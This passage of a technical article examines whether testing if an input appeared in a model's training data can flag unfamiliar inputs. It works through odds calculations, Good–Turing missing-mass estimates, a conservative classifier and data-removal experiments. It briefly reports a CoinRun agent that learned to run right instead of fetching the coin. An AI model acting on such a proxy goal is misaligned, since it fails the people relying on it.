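# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs by testing whether they appeared in the training data, and the limits of the test for online learners

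## What the test asks and the terms it needs

Out-of-distribution detection is the branch of machine learning that tries to recognise, while a model is in use, inputs unlike its training data. One of the most literal methods is to test whether the input appeared in that data. If it did not, it may lie outside the range in which anyone has checked the model, so the output deserves less trust.

Suppose a company trains a classifier to identify the breeds of house cats in photographs, and a user gives it a photograph of a lion. The classifier returns "Abyssinian" with 98% confidence. It is working as designed. The network computes a score for each breed, exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their sum, so the percentages add up to 100 whatever the picture shows. The 98% compares Abyssinian only with the other breeds on the list, which has no option for "not a house cat". A short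 tawny coat can be enough to favor Abyssinian in that comparison. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes the same failure in a classifier of cats and dogs that receives a picture of an airplane. Training rewards the model for finding features that separate cats from dogs, but does not require it to learn what separates airplanes from both. If the airplane has some of the features that separate cats from dogs, the model can label it confidently.

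### Why good results on held-out data do not carry over

The company will have tested its classifier before release, usually by setting aside some of the photographs and measuring the error on those. The *training set* is the finite collection of examples on which the developers trained the model. The *training distribution* is the assumed source of those examples, in this case whatever mix of owners, cameras and cats produced the photographs. The test can estimate the classifier's error on new photographs from that source only because the held-out photographs come from it too.

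Let R(f, P) be the expected error of a model f on inputs from a source P. The average error over independent draws from P approaches R(f, P) as the number of draws grows. If a classifier errs on 1% of 10,000 held-out photographs, its true error on P is very likely within about 0.2 percentage points of that. This average doesn't measure R(f, Q), the error on a different source Q, such as photographs from a safari park. Two classifiers that agree on every photograph from P would have identical held-out results even if they disagreed on every lion. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) states the general principle that average error on a sample can stand in for true error only while training and test data share one distribution. Applying the 1% figure to Q therefore requires an assumption about how the two sources are related.

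In practice they often are related, and the damage is partial. In *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples*, Li and Hoiem (2020) trained a network to tell cats from dogs on 20 dog breeds and 9 cat breeds, and held out five other dog breeds and three other cat breeds. The error was 1.6% on new photographs of the training breeds and 9.5% on the held-out breeds. Dogs of an unseen breed still look much like other dogs, so most answers were still correct. The confidence figures were less reliable. Across the study's four tasks, wrong answers given with at least 99% confidence were generally several times more common on the unseen kinds. Their explanation is that training constrains the output only where training inputs occur; elsewhere the output is whatever the fitted function happens to give.

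In a more recent case, the wildlife-camera classifier in *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) had a macro-F1 score (which combines precision and recall and averages over species) of 0.991 on held-out image crops and an accuracy of 0.901 on photographs from other datasets. The gap somewhat overstates the effect of the new source, because the second figure also includes the mistakes of a separate program that locates the animal in the frame before classification.

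### Out-of-distribution inputs and unfamiliar inputs

An *out-of-distribution* (OOD) input is one that comes from a source other than the training distribution. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) gives this usual definition and the usual reason for detecting such inputs, which is that neural networks tend to do well on data from the training distribution and worse on other data. Researchers divide these changes of source into two kinds. In a covariate shift, the inputs look different but the right answer for each stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. In a semantic shift, the relation between input and answer changes, typically because a new category appears, as when a classifier of cats and dogs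 receives a fox. The lion is also a semantic shift, because no label on the breed list is right for it.

The definition is hard to apply. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) took the test images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and brightened them in steps. Their network's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. There is no principled way to decide at which step the images left the training distribution, and Guérin and colleagues conclude that only the training examples themselves are unambiguously inside it. The definition is even harder to apply to a language model, because its training text comes from so many sources that it is difficult to name one that is clearly not among them.

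What a user really wants to catch is something else again. A 2016 research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, asks how a system could notice cases whose classification the training data leave heavily under-determined. Here an *unfamiliar* input means an input of that sort: the training data do not settle what the right output is. (Li and Hoiem use the word more loosely, for any input from a different source to which the labels still apply.)

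The agenda illustrates the idea with an old parable in which the US army trains a network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network works suspiciously well, but it has been sorting the pictures by brightness, because all the Soviet tanks were photographed in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud. Sorting by tank and sorting by brightness fit the training set equally well. The two rules give different answers for an American tank in the sun, and the army's intended rule can't be determined from the data.

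The story may be apocryphal, but researchers have produced the same kind of failure in experiments. Plaut's 2026 research agenda, *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, describes an agent trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player must reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so going right earned the same reward as getting the coin. By the end of training, the agent collected the coin about 95% of the time. When the experimenters moved the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand wall, jumping over obstacles as competently as before.

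More exactly, an input is unfamiliar if at least two plausible rules that fit the training set give different outputs for it. The result depends on which rules count as plausible. If every conceivable rule counts, then every input outside the training set is unfamiliar, since one can always take a rule that fits and change its output at that single point. If only one rule counts, no input is unfamiliar. Deciding which rules to consider therefore requires some judgement from outside the data. In the "Knows What It Knows" framework, which Taylor and colleagues discuss, the designer makes this judgement explicit by fixing a set of candidate rules. The learner discards those that the data contradict and returns a special "don't know" symbol when the remaining rules disagree significantly.

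So an input can be OOD without being unfamiliar. A Siamese photographed by moonlight comes from a new source, but any sensible rule learned from the daylight photographs may still classify it as a Siamese. An input from the training distribution can also be unfamiliar if, for example, it shows a breed so rare that several rules fit the few examples in the training set.

### The proposal

Call an input a *member* if it was in the training set and a *non-member* if it was not. The proposal that the following sections examine has three steps:

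1. Show that the input is a non-member.
2. Infer that the situation may be unfamiliar.
3. Abstain, ask a person, or fall back on an action known to be safe.

A *membership test* is any procedure that carries out the first step. If the tester has the training records, the test can be a *lookup*, a search through those records. Otherwise the tester has to judge from how the trained model behaves, which is called *membership inference*. Outsiders often lack the records because, as Plaut notes, the developers of most large language models do not release the training data.

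Most of the difficulty is in inferring that an input is unfamiliar because it was absent from the training data. Nearly every photograph that a classifier receives in use is not in its training data, including photographs of ordinary house cats. How strongly absence indicates unfamiliarity depends on how thoroughly the training set covers the source it was drawn from.

The last step is needed because more computation cannot settle a question that the training data leave open. Plaut's example is a robot that learned to make coffee on an uncluttered counter and now finds a vase there. Its training data don't determine whether breaking the vase would be good, bad or neutral, but a person could quickly tell it. Constant human supervision would also work, but Plaut regards it as impractical once many systems are running, and people may respond too slowly to check every action in advance. He therefore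 argues for systems that request supervision when they detect a shift or are uncertain, and that do nothing, or follow some fallback policy, until help arrives. He concedes that even this stops working when there are too many systems per supervisor. Each alarm takes some of a person's attention, so a test that flags every non-member would leave the supervisor no attention for anything else.

### Three questions that are easily run together

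In *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, the 2021 paper that introduced the detection method GradNorm, Huang, Geng and Li begin by asking whether a model is making "a faithful prediction for something it was trained on" or an unreliable one for something it "has not been exposed to during training". This natural framing combines three questions whose answers can differ: whether the input was in the training data, whether it came from the same source as that data, and whether the prediction is reliable.

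The test checks whether an exact copy of the input is in the record of training data, so the answer is yes or no. A photograph an owner took of her Siamese cat this morning was not in the training set, even if last year's photograph of the same cat on the same sofa was.

*Does the input come from the training distribution?* This morning's photograph plausibly does, if the company gathered its pictures from owners like her, but the lion does not. The answer to this question depends on how we describe the source, as the brightened images showed.

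Whether a model f will handle an input well depends on whether the input is in the model's scope, which Guérin and colleagues define as the set of inputs x for which f(x) equals the true answer. They argue that a monitor should look for inputs outside that set. Replacing the network with another trained on the same photographs changes the scope but not an input's membership or source. The lion is out of scope, while the moonlit Siamese may be in scope for one network but not for another.

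Whether an input appeared in the training data does not determine whether a model will classify it correctly. The network that Guérin and colleagues used misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. For the wildlife photographs from other datasets, the predicted species was correct about nine times in ten.

Guérin and colleagues also measured how much a perfect test of an image's source would help. They paired each of three training datasets with nine OOD datasets and used two network designs, which gave 54 combinations. Because they knew where each image came from, they could simulate a detector that rejects every OOD image and accepts all others, and count how many of the network's errors it caught. Such a detector does best when the OOD images show only new classes, because the network is wrong on all of them. Even then, it caught less than 93% of the errors in the median case. The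 rest were errors on images from the training distribution, which the detector accepts by design. With altered or adversarially perturbed images, it missed more errors and also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly.

This is a strong argument against treating "not OOD" as a guarantee of correctness, but a weaker one against using membership as a warning, because a warning can miss some errors and still be useful. A builder should therefore decide in advance which of the three questions the alarm will be used to answer, and test it on that question.

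### Neighbouring terms and the measures of success

*Anomaly detection* scores how unusual an input is relative to a body of normal data. A hairless Sphynx among thousands of long-haired cats is an anomaly even if its photograph is in the training set. Li, Lu and colleagues stress that such an outlier may come from a sparse region of the training distribution rather than from a different source.

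A *frozen model* is one whose parameters do not change while it is in use. An *online learner* keeps updating itself from the inputs it receives. Doorenbos (2024) gives an example from the field, a detector that starts from a set of unlabelled training images and is then updated during deployment. The *reference set* is the data against which one judges an input's familiarity. For a frozen model, this is normally the training set, which stays fixed. For an online learner, the right choice of reference set is not obvious, and a later section discusses this problem.

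Two rates describe how well an alarm works. The *false alarm rate* is the share of familiar inputs it flags, and the *detection rate* is the share of unfamiliar inputs it flags. Suppose a test gives higher scores to more suspicious inputs. Five familiar inputs score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7, and four unfamiliar ones score 5, 6, 8 and 9. If the test flags inputs that score at or above a threshold of 6, it flags one of the five familiar inputs and three of the four unfamiliar ones, so its false alarm rate is 20% and its detection rate is 75%. Raising the threshold to 8 removes the false alarm but lowers the detection rate to 50%.

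The *AUC* (area under the curve, also written AUROC) summarizes the scores without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a random positive case, meaning one the test is meant to find, scores higher than a random negative one. In the example there are 5 × 4 = 20 pairs, and the unfamiliar input scores higher in all but two, which pair the familiar input at 7 with the unfamiliar ones at 5 and 6. The AUC is therefore 18/20, or 0.9. On average, random scoring gives 0.5. Li, Lu and colleagues report an AUC of 0.537 in a setting similar to the lion example. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, showed it dogs, and scored each picture by how far the network's internal features for it lay from those for the training images. The AUC was close to chance because the network had learned nothing that distinguished dogs from cats.

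Many papers report "FPR95" or "FPR@95", the share of OOD inputs that a detector wrongly accepts when its threshold lets 95% of in-distribution inputs through. In the terms used here, the false alarm rate is 5% and the detection rate is 100% minus the reported figure. Li, Lu and colleagues tested 14 image models trained on ImageNet, a collection with a thousand classes. Scores based on the models' output confidence had an average FPR@95 above 60%, which means an average detection rate below 40%. Such figures are measured on inputs from another dataset, so they give detection rates for OOD inputs. The rate for unfamiliar inputs could be higher or lower.

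## When absence from the training data signals an unfamiliar input

Absence from the training data is hardly a warning for the cat-breed classifier, because ordinary photographs are nearly always absent too. But if a robot that has driven the same warehouse aisles for a year reaches a state that matches nothing in its records, something has probably changed. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, quantifies this difference. The result depends mostly on how often ordinary inputs are absent.

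### The odds calculation

Let p be the share of incoming inputs that are unfamiliar. Before any test, the odds that the next input is unfamiliar are p/(1 − p). Learning that the input is absent from the training set multiplies these odds by

P(absent | unfamiliar) / P(absent | familiar).

The numerator of this fraction is 1 if unfamiliar inputs are always absent from the training data, and the definition of "unfamiliar" nearly guarantees that they are. Every rule that fits the training set gives the recorded answer for any input in that set, so plausible rules cannot disagree about those inputs. The exceptions are inputs recorded with no answer or with conflicting answers.

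The bottom of the fraction is the *missing mass*, M, the probability that the next input from the training distribution is one the training set does not contain. (This assumes that familiar inputs come from the training distribution.) Absence therefore multiplies the odds by 1/M, and the probability that an absent input is unfamiliar is

p / (p + (1 − p)M).

If half of all ordinary inputs are absent from the training data, an input's absence doubles the odds that it is unfamiliar. If only one in a thousand is absent, absence multiplies those odds by a thousand. An absent input is more than 50% likely to be unfamiliar only when M, the fraction of ordinary inputs that are absent, is smaller than p/(1 − p), where p is the fraction of all inputs that are unfamiliar. This condition is demanding when unfamiliar inputs are rare, because M must then be smaller than roughly p.

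A match in the records instead brings the odds to zero, whatever the value of M. This only means the data determine the right answer, and the model can still get it wrong.

### Estimating the missing mass

Nobody can observe M directly, because it concerns inputs that have not arrived yet. The usual estimate, known as Good–Turing, needs only a count from the training set:

M ≈ N1/n,

where n is the number of training inputs and N1 is the number of distinct inputs that occur exactly once. Suppose a robot's log has ten entries: five at the charging dock, three in an aisle, one on a ramp and one in a lift. Two states occur once, so the estimate is 2/10. About one new entry in five should be a state that is not in the log.

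The estimate works by treating each training input in turn as if it had just arrived, and checking whether it appears among the others. The check fails only for inputs that occur exactly once, so the share of failed checks is N1/n. Because all the inputs came from the same source, each check is a fair substitute for testing a new input. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gives the formal version, which is that N1/n and M are very nearly equal when averaged over the training sets one might have drawn.

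I. J. Good published the estimate in 1953, in a paper on the population frequencies of species. In that setting, it estimates how likely the next animal is to belong to a species that nobody has recorded. *The Missing Mass Problem* (2011) cites that paper and Good's later account of how Alan Turing had anticipated this kind of statistics while working on the naval Enigma cipher.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a guarantee by McAllester and Ortiz that holds for any source. With probability at least 1 − γ, the estimate lies within 1/n + 2.42√(ln(4/γ)/n) of the true M. For 100,000 inputs and 95% confidence, the margin is about 0.016. This hardly matters if M is 0.95, but it matters a great deal if M is small, because the test uses 1/M. If the estimate is 0.002, 1/M appears to be 500, but the true M could be as high as 0.018, which would make 1/M only about 55.

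This is a worst case, and the usual error is much smaller. If N1 is 200 and the rare events it counts are largely independent, it will typically vary by about 14 from one sample to another. But no estimator can do much better than Good–Turing in the worst case. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the largest mean squared error of Good–Turing at just over 0.6/n, a typical error of about 0.0025 for 100,000 inputs, and shows that no other estimator can guarantee better than 0.25/n, or about 0.0016. Small values of M are especially hard to estimate. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) shows that no method can estimate M accurately in relative terms for every possible source, so some assumption about the source is needed. Even when N1 = 0, then, an input's absence from the training data does not prove that it is out of distribution.

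Good–Turing also assumes that the inputs are independent draws from one source, which is often untrue of logs. A robot that records ten frames a second will record a spilled pallet dozens of times in one pass. No state from that incident occurs exactly once, so the incident adds nothing to N1, even though the next spill will probably bring new states. A better method is to count, for each day, the states that occur on no other day.

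Deduplication causes the opposite error. It leaves every item in the training set occurring once, which makes the estimate 1, so the count has to come from the data before deduplication. Finally, M describes the training distribution, and inputs in use may differ from it in harmless ways. If the warehouse lighting changes, ordinary inputs will be absent more often than M suggests, and absence will be weaker evidence.

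### A warehouse robot and a free-text assistant

Consider two invented systems. Each has 100,000 training inputs, and in each case one incoming input in a thousand is unfamiliar.

The warehouse robot records a few coarse readings: which stretch of aisle it is in, whether it is carrying a load, and whether something blocks the way. Most combinations recur constantly, and only 200 occur exactly once, so M is about 0.002 and the factor is 500. Absence from the training data therefore raises the odds that an input is unfamiliar from 1:999 to 500:999, a probability of about 33%. Equivalently, out of 100,000 new inputs, all 100 unfamiliar ones and about 200 of the 99,900 familiar ones are absent, so about one alarm in three is genuine.

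The assistant answers typed requests, and its test checks whether their exact wording appeared in the training data. People seldom phrase a request in exactly the same words, so 95,000 of the training requests occur only once. M is therefore about 0.95 and the factor about 1.05, so a flag raises the probability that a request is unfamiliar from 0.1% to 0.105%. The test is useless because it flags about 95,000 of 100,000 new requests to catch the 100 that are unfamiliar.

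Real image collections are more like the assistant. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, counted near-duplicates (copies up to small shifts or crops) between ImageNet's training set and several test sets. Only 2.67% of the images in ImageNet's validation set had one, so even with this looser kind of match, M is about 0.97 and absence multiplies the odds by 1.03. Among sketches of the same objects, which come from a different source, 0.04% had a near-duplicate. A test that flags every image without a near-duplicate would therefore flag 99.96% of the sketches and 97.33% of the ordinary photographs.

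### Grouping inputs so that they recur

Absence from the training data becomes informative when the test looks for groups of inputs instead of exact inputs, provided the groups are coarse enough that ordinary inputs repeatedly fall into the same ones. The robot's designers already did this when they reduced its camera images to a few readings. The assistant's designers could group requests by topic and type, then check whether the training set contains any request from the same group as the new one. The Good–Turing estimate still applies, but N1 is now the number of groups that contain exactly one training input.

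Coarser groups also hide unfamiliar inputs. Suppose the robot often met cardboard boxes in its aisles during training and learned to push them aside, but never met a person kneeling to pick something up. Both give the reading "way blocked". The rules "push whatever is in the way" and "push boxes" fit the training data equally well but differ on the kneeling person, so the person is an unfamiliar input. The lookup still finds thousands of matches for "way blocked", so it doesn't flag the person.

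Let a be the share of unfamiliar inputs that fall into a group with no training inputs. Absence then multiplies the odds by a/M, and the test misses a share 1 − a of the unfamiliar inputs. These are invented figures for the assistant, again with one unfamiliar request in a thousand:

| What counts as a match | M | a | Factor a/M | Probability of "unfamiliar" when absent | Unfamiliar requests missed |
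|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same wording | 0.95 | 1 | 1.05 | 0.1% | 0% |
| Same topic and kind of request | 0.005 | 0.6 | 120 | 11% | 40% |
| Same broad topic | 0.0001 | 0.02 | 200 | 17% | 98% |

An alarm is most likely to be correct when the groups are broad topics, but the test then misses 98% of unfamiliar requests. A high factor alone therefore doesn't justify a grouping.

A builder can estimate M for any grouping from the training data. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) extends the Good–Turing estimate to inputs matched by distance. For a radius r, the estimate is the share of training inputs with no other training input within r. Computing it for several radii shows how loose a match has to be before ordinary inputs recur.

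The builder cannot estimate a from the training data, because that requires examples of unfamiliar inputs. The builder must instead judge which differences between inputs matter, which is the same as deciding which rules are plausible. If every plausible rule treats all the inputs in a group alike, one training example determines the answer for the whole group, and a is 1. If some plausible rule separates a kneeling person from a box, a group containing both is too coarse.

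### Taylor's conservative classifier

Looking up an input in the training data gives only a yes or a no. Jessica Taylor, first author of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2016 agenda, derived a graded alternative called a conservative classifier. It starts from the fact that good average performance on the training distribution gives a weak guarantee about inputs from elsewhere.

Let p_train(x) be the probability of input x under the training distribution, and let p_test(x) be the system's own prediction of how likely x is to come next. Using the classifier's answer on x has some unknown cost c(x), which is never negative. All that testing has established is that the average cost on the training distribution is at most 1. Abstaining, for example by asking a person, always costs k. The system uses the classifier on x with probability π(x), and Taylor's rule sets

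π(x) = min{1, d · p_train(x)/p_test(x)},

where d is a ceiling on the expected cost of the answers the system uses.

In the worst cost function that testing could have missed, a single input x has cost c(x) = 1/p_train(x) and every other input has cost zero, which still gives an average of 1. An input that makes up a millionth of the training distribution could thus have a cost of a million. If x now comes up with probability p_test(x), and the system uses the classifier on it with probability π(x), the expected cost is p_test(x)π(x)/p_train(x). To keep this within d, π(x) must be no more than d · p_train(x)/p_test(x).

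The limit is also sufficient. If π(x) stays within it at every input, the expected cost is at most d times the average cost on the training distribution, and so at most d, however the costs are spread. The rule uses the classifier as often as the limit allows.

The designer still has to choose the ceiling d. With a higher ceiling, the system asks people fewer questions but is more exposed to hidden costs. Taylor chooses the value that minimizes the worst-case total of the two. Suppose 99% of a cat classifier's training distribution is daylight photographs and 1% is night photographs, while the system predicts that its inputs will be 90% daylight photographs, 9% night photographs and 1% lions. If k is 10, the best value of d is about 0.91. The classifier then answers on every daylight photograph, about one in ten night photographs, and no lions. For a series of inputs, the rule is the same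 except that the expected number of times x will occur replaces p_test(x).

A membership test is a crude version of this rule. If we estimate p_train(x) as the input's share of the training records, an absent input gets a value of zero, and the system never uses the classifier on it. Taylor's rule also limits use of the classifier on inputs that were present in training but have since become much more common, such as the night photographs, which a membership test would accept.

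In return, the rule needs much more information, including the training distribution and an accurate prediction of the system's next input. The derivation for a series also assumes that costs add up across inputs and that earlier decisions do not affect later inputs. The (second) assumption is false for a robot that moves things around. Taylor was also uneasy that the rule leaves some chance of using the classifier on every input that was possible in training, however suspicious the input looks.

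Taylor noticed that timestamps cause a further problem, which is just as serious for a lookup. If inputs carry timestamps, every new input is later than everything in the training set, so it is always identifiably different and the system will reject nearly all new inputs. In the odds calculation, this corresponds to M = 1, where absence provides no evidence. Serial numbers, session identifiers and slow wear on a camera lens can have the same effect.

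The natural fix is to delete the timestamp before comparing inputs, but like other forms of grouping, this can hide differences that matter. The date is irrelevant to a cat's breed, but it affects the right answer when someone asks an assistant who the prime minister is. A match with a three-year-old record would make that question seem familiar even though the answer may have changed. Taylor suggested that an extra constraint on the classifier might solve the problem, but did not work out what it should be.

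### Whether models do worse on what was absent

Flagging inputs that were absent from the training data is useful only if models make more mistakes on them. Several research groups have tested this by removing data, retraining the model and measuring the change in its errors. The result depends heavily on how much related material they remove along with the input.

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measured the effect of removing a single example from the training data. They defined the memorization of a training example as the probability that a model labels it correctly after training with it, minus the probability after training without it. Retraining separately for each example would have taken millions of runs, so they trained 2,000 networks on random 70% subsets of ImageNet and, for each image, compared the networks trained with it to those trained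 without it.

The difference was at least 0.3 for about 32% of the images. Images with a difference near 1 were atypical, ambiguous or mislabelled. For clearly typical images the difference was close to zero, presumably because many similar images remained in the training data.

Feldman and Zhang also studied test images from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in a hundred classes. They found 888 test images that depended strongly on particular training images, usually just one. When they removed those training images and retrained, accuracy fell from 72.1% to 45.4% on the 888, but only from 76.1% to 73.5% on the whole test set. They had chosen the 888 for this dependence, so the larger drop is close to the most that absence can cause in this setting. Both experiments used an image classifier from the mid-2010s and are now dated, but repeating them on a large modern model would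 require thousands of full training runs.

The experiment by Mayilvahanan and colleagues also used an older model, CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021. CLIP learns from captioned web images and classifies a picture by matching it with the names of the classes. When trained on LAION, a collection of about 400 million web images, it correctly classified 35% of sketches that had no similar image in LAION and up to 69% of those that had a duplicate. Absence from the training data may not have caused this gap, because drawings that appear often on the web may also be easier to recognize.

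Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore removed images and retrained. They started with 200 million LAION images plus ImageNet's training set. For each picture in a test set of sketches, they deleted every LAION image that was more similar to it than any ImageNet training image was. Retraining without these 8.3 million images lowered accuracy on the sketches from 50.2% to 44.8%. The same procedure for a test set of artistic renditions lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 69.5%.

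Models trained only on ImageNet, with the same accuracy as the retrained CLIP on ordinary photographs, would be expected to get about 14% of the sketches right. The retrained CLIP did about 30 points better, although its nearest training images were no closer to the sketches than those models' were. An alarm for every sketch without a close match would have stopped many correct answers. But the deletion was narrow enough that CLIP had still seen plenty of sketches. If a test image was a sketch of a dog, for example, sketches of other animals stayed in the training data.

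Coverage of a whole subject seems to matter more. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) counted how often 4,029 concepts, such as "goldfish" or "brushing teeth", occurred in five training datasets. They compared these counts with the performance of 34 image models from the era of CLIP and Stable Diffusion. Performance rose linearly as frequency rose exponentially, so going from 100 examples to 1,000 helped about as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000.

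The pattern persisted in a CLIP model trained without the 50 million images most similar to the test sets, so near-copies of test images do not explain it. Common concepts may still be easier for other reasons. But if frequency itself is responsible, a lookup that checks only whether a concept appeared discards useful information. A concept with three training examples counts as present, although the model has probably learned it badly. A builder could record the number of matches and treat a very low count as a weaker form of absence.

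Recent experiments on language models separate the effect of removing relevant text from the effect of removing text in general. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) took a 572-million-parameter model trained on English text and continued its training on Persian. They tested it in Persian on 500 facts, such as where Albert Einstein died, with four plausible wrong answers for each. They then repeated the training with different parts of the Persian text removed.

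| Change to the Persian text | Share of text removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 46.6% |
| Remove random sentences that mention no tested subject or answer | 7.8% | 47.2% |
| Remove sentences that mention both subject and answer | 0.6% | 40.0% |
| Remove all sentences that mention the subject | 8.5% | 32.4% |
| Replace those sentences with neutral ones that keep the subject's name | 8.1% | 28.0% |

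Guessing would score 20%, and the model scored 26.0% before training on any Persian. Removing every mention of the subjects therefore cancelled about two thirds of the gain from Persian training, while removing a similar amount of unrelated text cancelled none of it. Removing only the sentences that contained both subject and answer had less than half as much effect. Oji and colleagues suspect that the model learned the rest from passages where the subject and answer appear in separate sentences.

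The neutral sentences show how a badly chosen group can mislead. Every subject's name still occurs in that version of the training text, so a lookup by name would find them all. But accuracy was the lowest of any version, because the sentences around the names contained nothing relevant. Oji and colleagues suggest that repeating the neutral sentences may even have weakened what the model had learned in English.

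English text also made up for some of what was missing in Persian. With all Persian mentions of the subjects removed, the model was tested in Persian on facts it knew in English. It answered about half correctly when the subject occurred between 100,000 and 10 million times in the English text, but did little better than a model with no Persian training when the subject occurred fewer than 1,000 times. A lookup should therefore cover every stage of training, because material absent from the latest stage may have appeared in an earlier one.

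In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) also found that indirect mentions matter, this time in larger models. They re-ran short stretches of early training for the 1-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2, an open language model. Each time, they replaced documents related to facts that the model had originally learned during that stretch.

Replacing only the documents that mentioned a fact's subject and answer together lowered accuracy, but it stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above the score for always giving the most common answer. Some of the remaining accuracy may have come from earlier stretches of training, which the experiment left unchanged. Replacing every document that mentioned either the subject or the answer prevented the model from learning the facts at all. This affected between 17% and 44% of the documents, yet accuracy on other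 facts barely changed.

For the many questions that have no single subject and answer to search for, Nadkarni and colleagues found related documents with a standard keyword-ranking method. Replacing the highest-ranked documents lowered the 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on science questions it had just learned from 89.8% to 48.3%. Always guessing the same answer would score 25%. An ordinary search can therefore find much of the material a model relies on, but not all of it. The models tested are much smaller than today's leading commercial ones, for which the size of the effect is still unknown.

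A model may gain little from a single exact copy of an input in its training data. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reports on language models with 34 million to 344 million parameters, trained on text that included between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test problems from MATH, a mathematics benchmark. Scores rose with the number of copies, with a sharp improvement at around 100. A lookup would find a match whether the training text held one copy or a thousand, so for these small models a match was weak evidence that the answer would be right.

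The absence of an exact copy can be equally uninformative. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched training data of the open model Olmo 3 for items that pose the same problem as a test item in different words. They found at least one for 76% of the problems in CodeForces and for every problem in MBPP, both programming benchmarks. None of the standard filtering methods they tried, most of which look for matching text, caught more than 6.5% of these items. A lookup by wording would class most of these problems as absent, even though the training data show how to solve them.

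They also trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the problems in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on that half and by about as much on the other half, which had not been in the added training data in any form. Accuracy barely changed when they trained the model on the texts closest to MuSR in embedding space, a numerical representation that places texts with similar content near each other. Apparently the model benefited from seeing problems built in the same way, a similarity that a search for shared wording or similar topics would miss. A builder therefore has to decide what counts as a match before searching the training records.

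## Looking the input up in the training records

Looking up an input requires a complete record of the training data. It also requires deciding how to normalise the data, what size of unit to compare, which kind of index to build, and what counts as a match.

### Assembling the record

Developers usually train a language model in stages. They first train it on a huge general collection of text (pretraining), then on a smaller set of example conversations (fine-tuning). Often they also use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and the training favors those that score well. The training records have to cover all of these stages, as the experiment with Persian text showed.

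The later stages are easy to overlook because they are small. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that searches the complete training data of the OLMo language models. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, the data consist of 4,575 billion *tokens* (the words and word fragments that a language model processes) from pretraining, 34 billion from a middle stage, and 1.6 billion from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The last group makes up about 0.03% of the total. But when the model solved a problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the tool found one line of its calculation word for word in that 0.03%. (Such a match does not prove that the document caused the answer, as the tool's makers warn.)

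In reinforcement learning, a model also learns from answers it generates during training, so the record needs to include those answers as well as the prompts. For a robot that learned by trial and error, the record should include every state the robot passed through, both in simulation and in the warehouse.

The index should also contain the data as the model received them. Developers filter their raw data before training, so an index of the raw data would include some items that the model never saw.

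### Normalising the data and choosing a unit

Normalising removes differences that should not count, such as timestamps, from both the records and the new input. In *Data Portraits*, Marone and Van Durme (2023) built an index of the Pile, a public collection of text for training language models. They normalise spaces so that a snippet of code matches at any indentation. The search index in *StarCoder* (2023), a paper on a code-writing model, also converts everything to lower case and replaces accented letters with plain ones.

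Each of these normalisation steps can erase a difference that matters. Lowercasing turns "Polish" into "polish", and removing indentation can change what a Python program does. Normalising the records and the input differently is worse, because it can make almost every input look absent from the records. A builder can catch this mistake by running some training records through the test, which should find all of them.

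The unit of comparison can be the whole input, a passage, an *n-gram* (a run of n consecutive characters, words or tokens) or, for a robot, a discretised state (sensor readings rounded into a limited number of combinations). Shorter units recur more often. In a large part of the Pile, Marone and Van Durme found that 1.6% of 50-character runs occurred again elsewhere, compared with 7.5% of 25-character runs and 79% of 10-character runs. The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass M is therefore about 0.98 for 50-character runs, 0.93 for 25-character runs and 0.21 for 10-character runs. The absence of a 50-character run multiplies the odds that an input is unfamiliar by only 1.02. The absence of a 10-character run multiplies them by almost 5, but ten characters reveal little about a request's meaning.

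Rounding can put nearly identical inputs in different cells. If a robot rounds its position to the nearest metre, 4.49 m and 4.51 m are only two centimetres apart but round to 4 m and 5 m. Searching the neighbouring cells as well prevents an alarm over such a small difference.

### Hashing and Bloom filters

The simplest index is a set of hashes. A hash function turns any input into a number of fixed length and always gives the same number for the same input. With a good 256-bit function, two different inputs practically never share a number. The builder stores the hash of every training unit, then hashes each new input and checks whether the result is in the set. A billion hashes take up 32 GB. The test finds only exact copies, so a training photograph counts as new if it has been cropped or saved in another format.

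A *Bloom filter* needs much less space but sometimes reports an absent unit as present. It consists of an array of m bits, all initially 0, and k hash functions that each map a unit to a position in the array.

1. To store a unit, compute its k positions and set those bits to 1.
2. To test an input, compute its k positions and read the bits.
3. If any of them is 0, report "absent". If all of them are 1, report "present".

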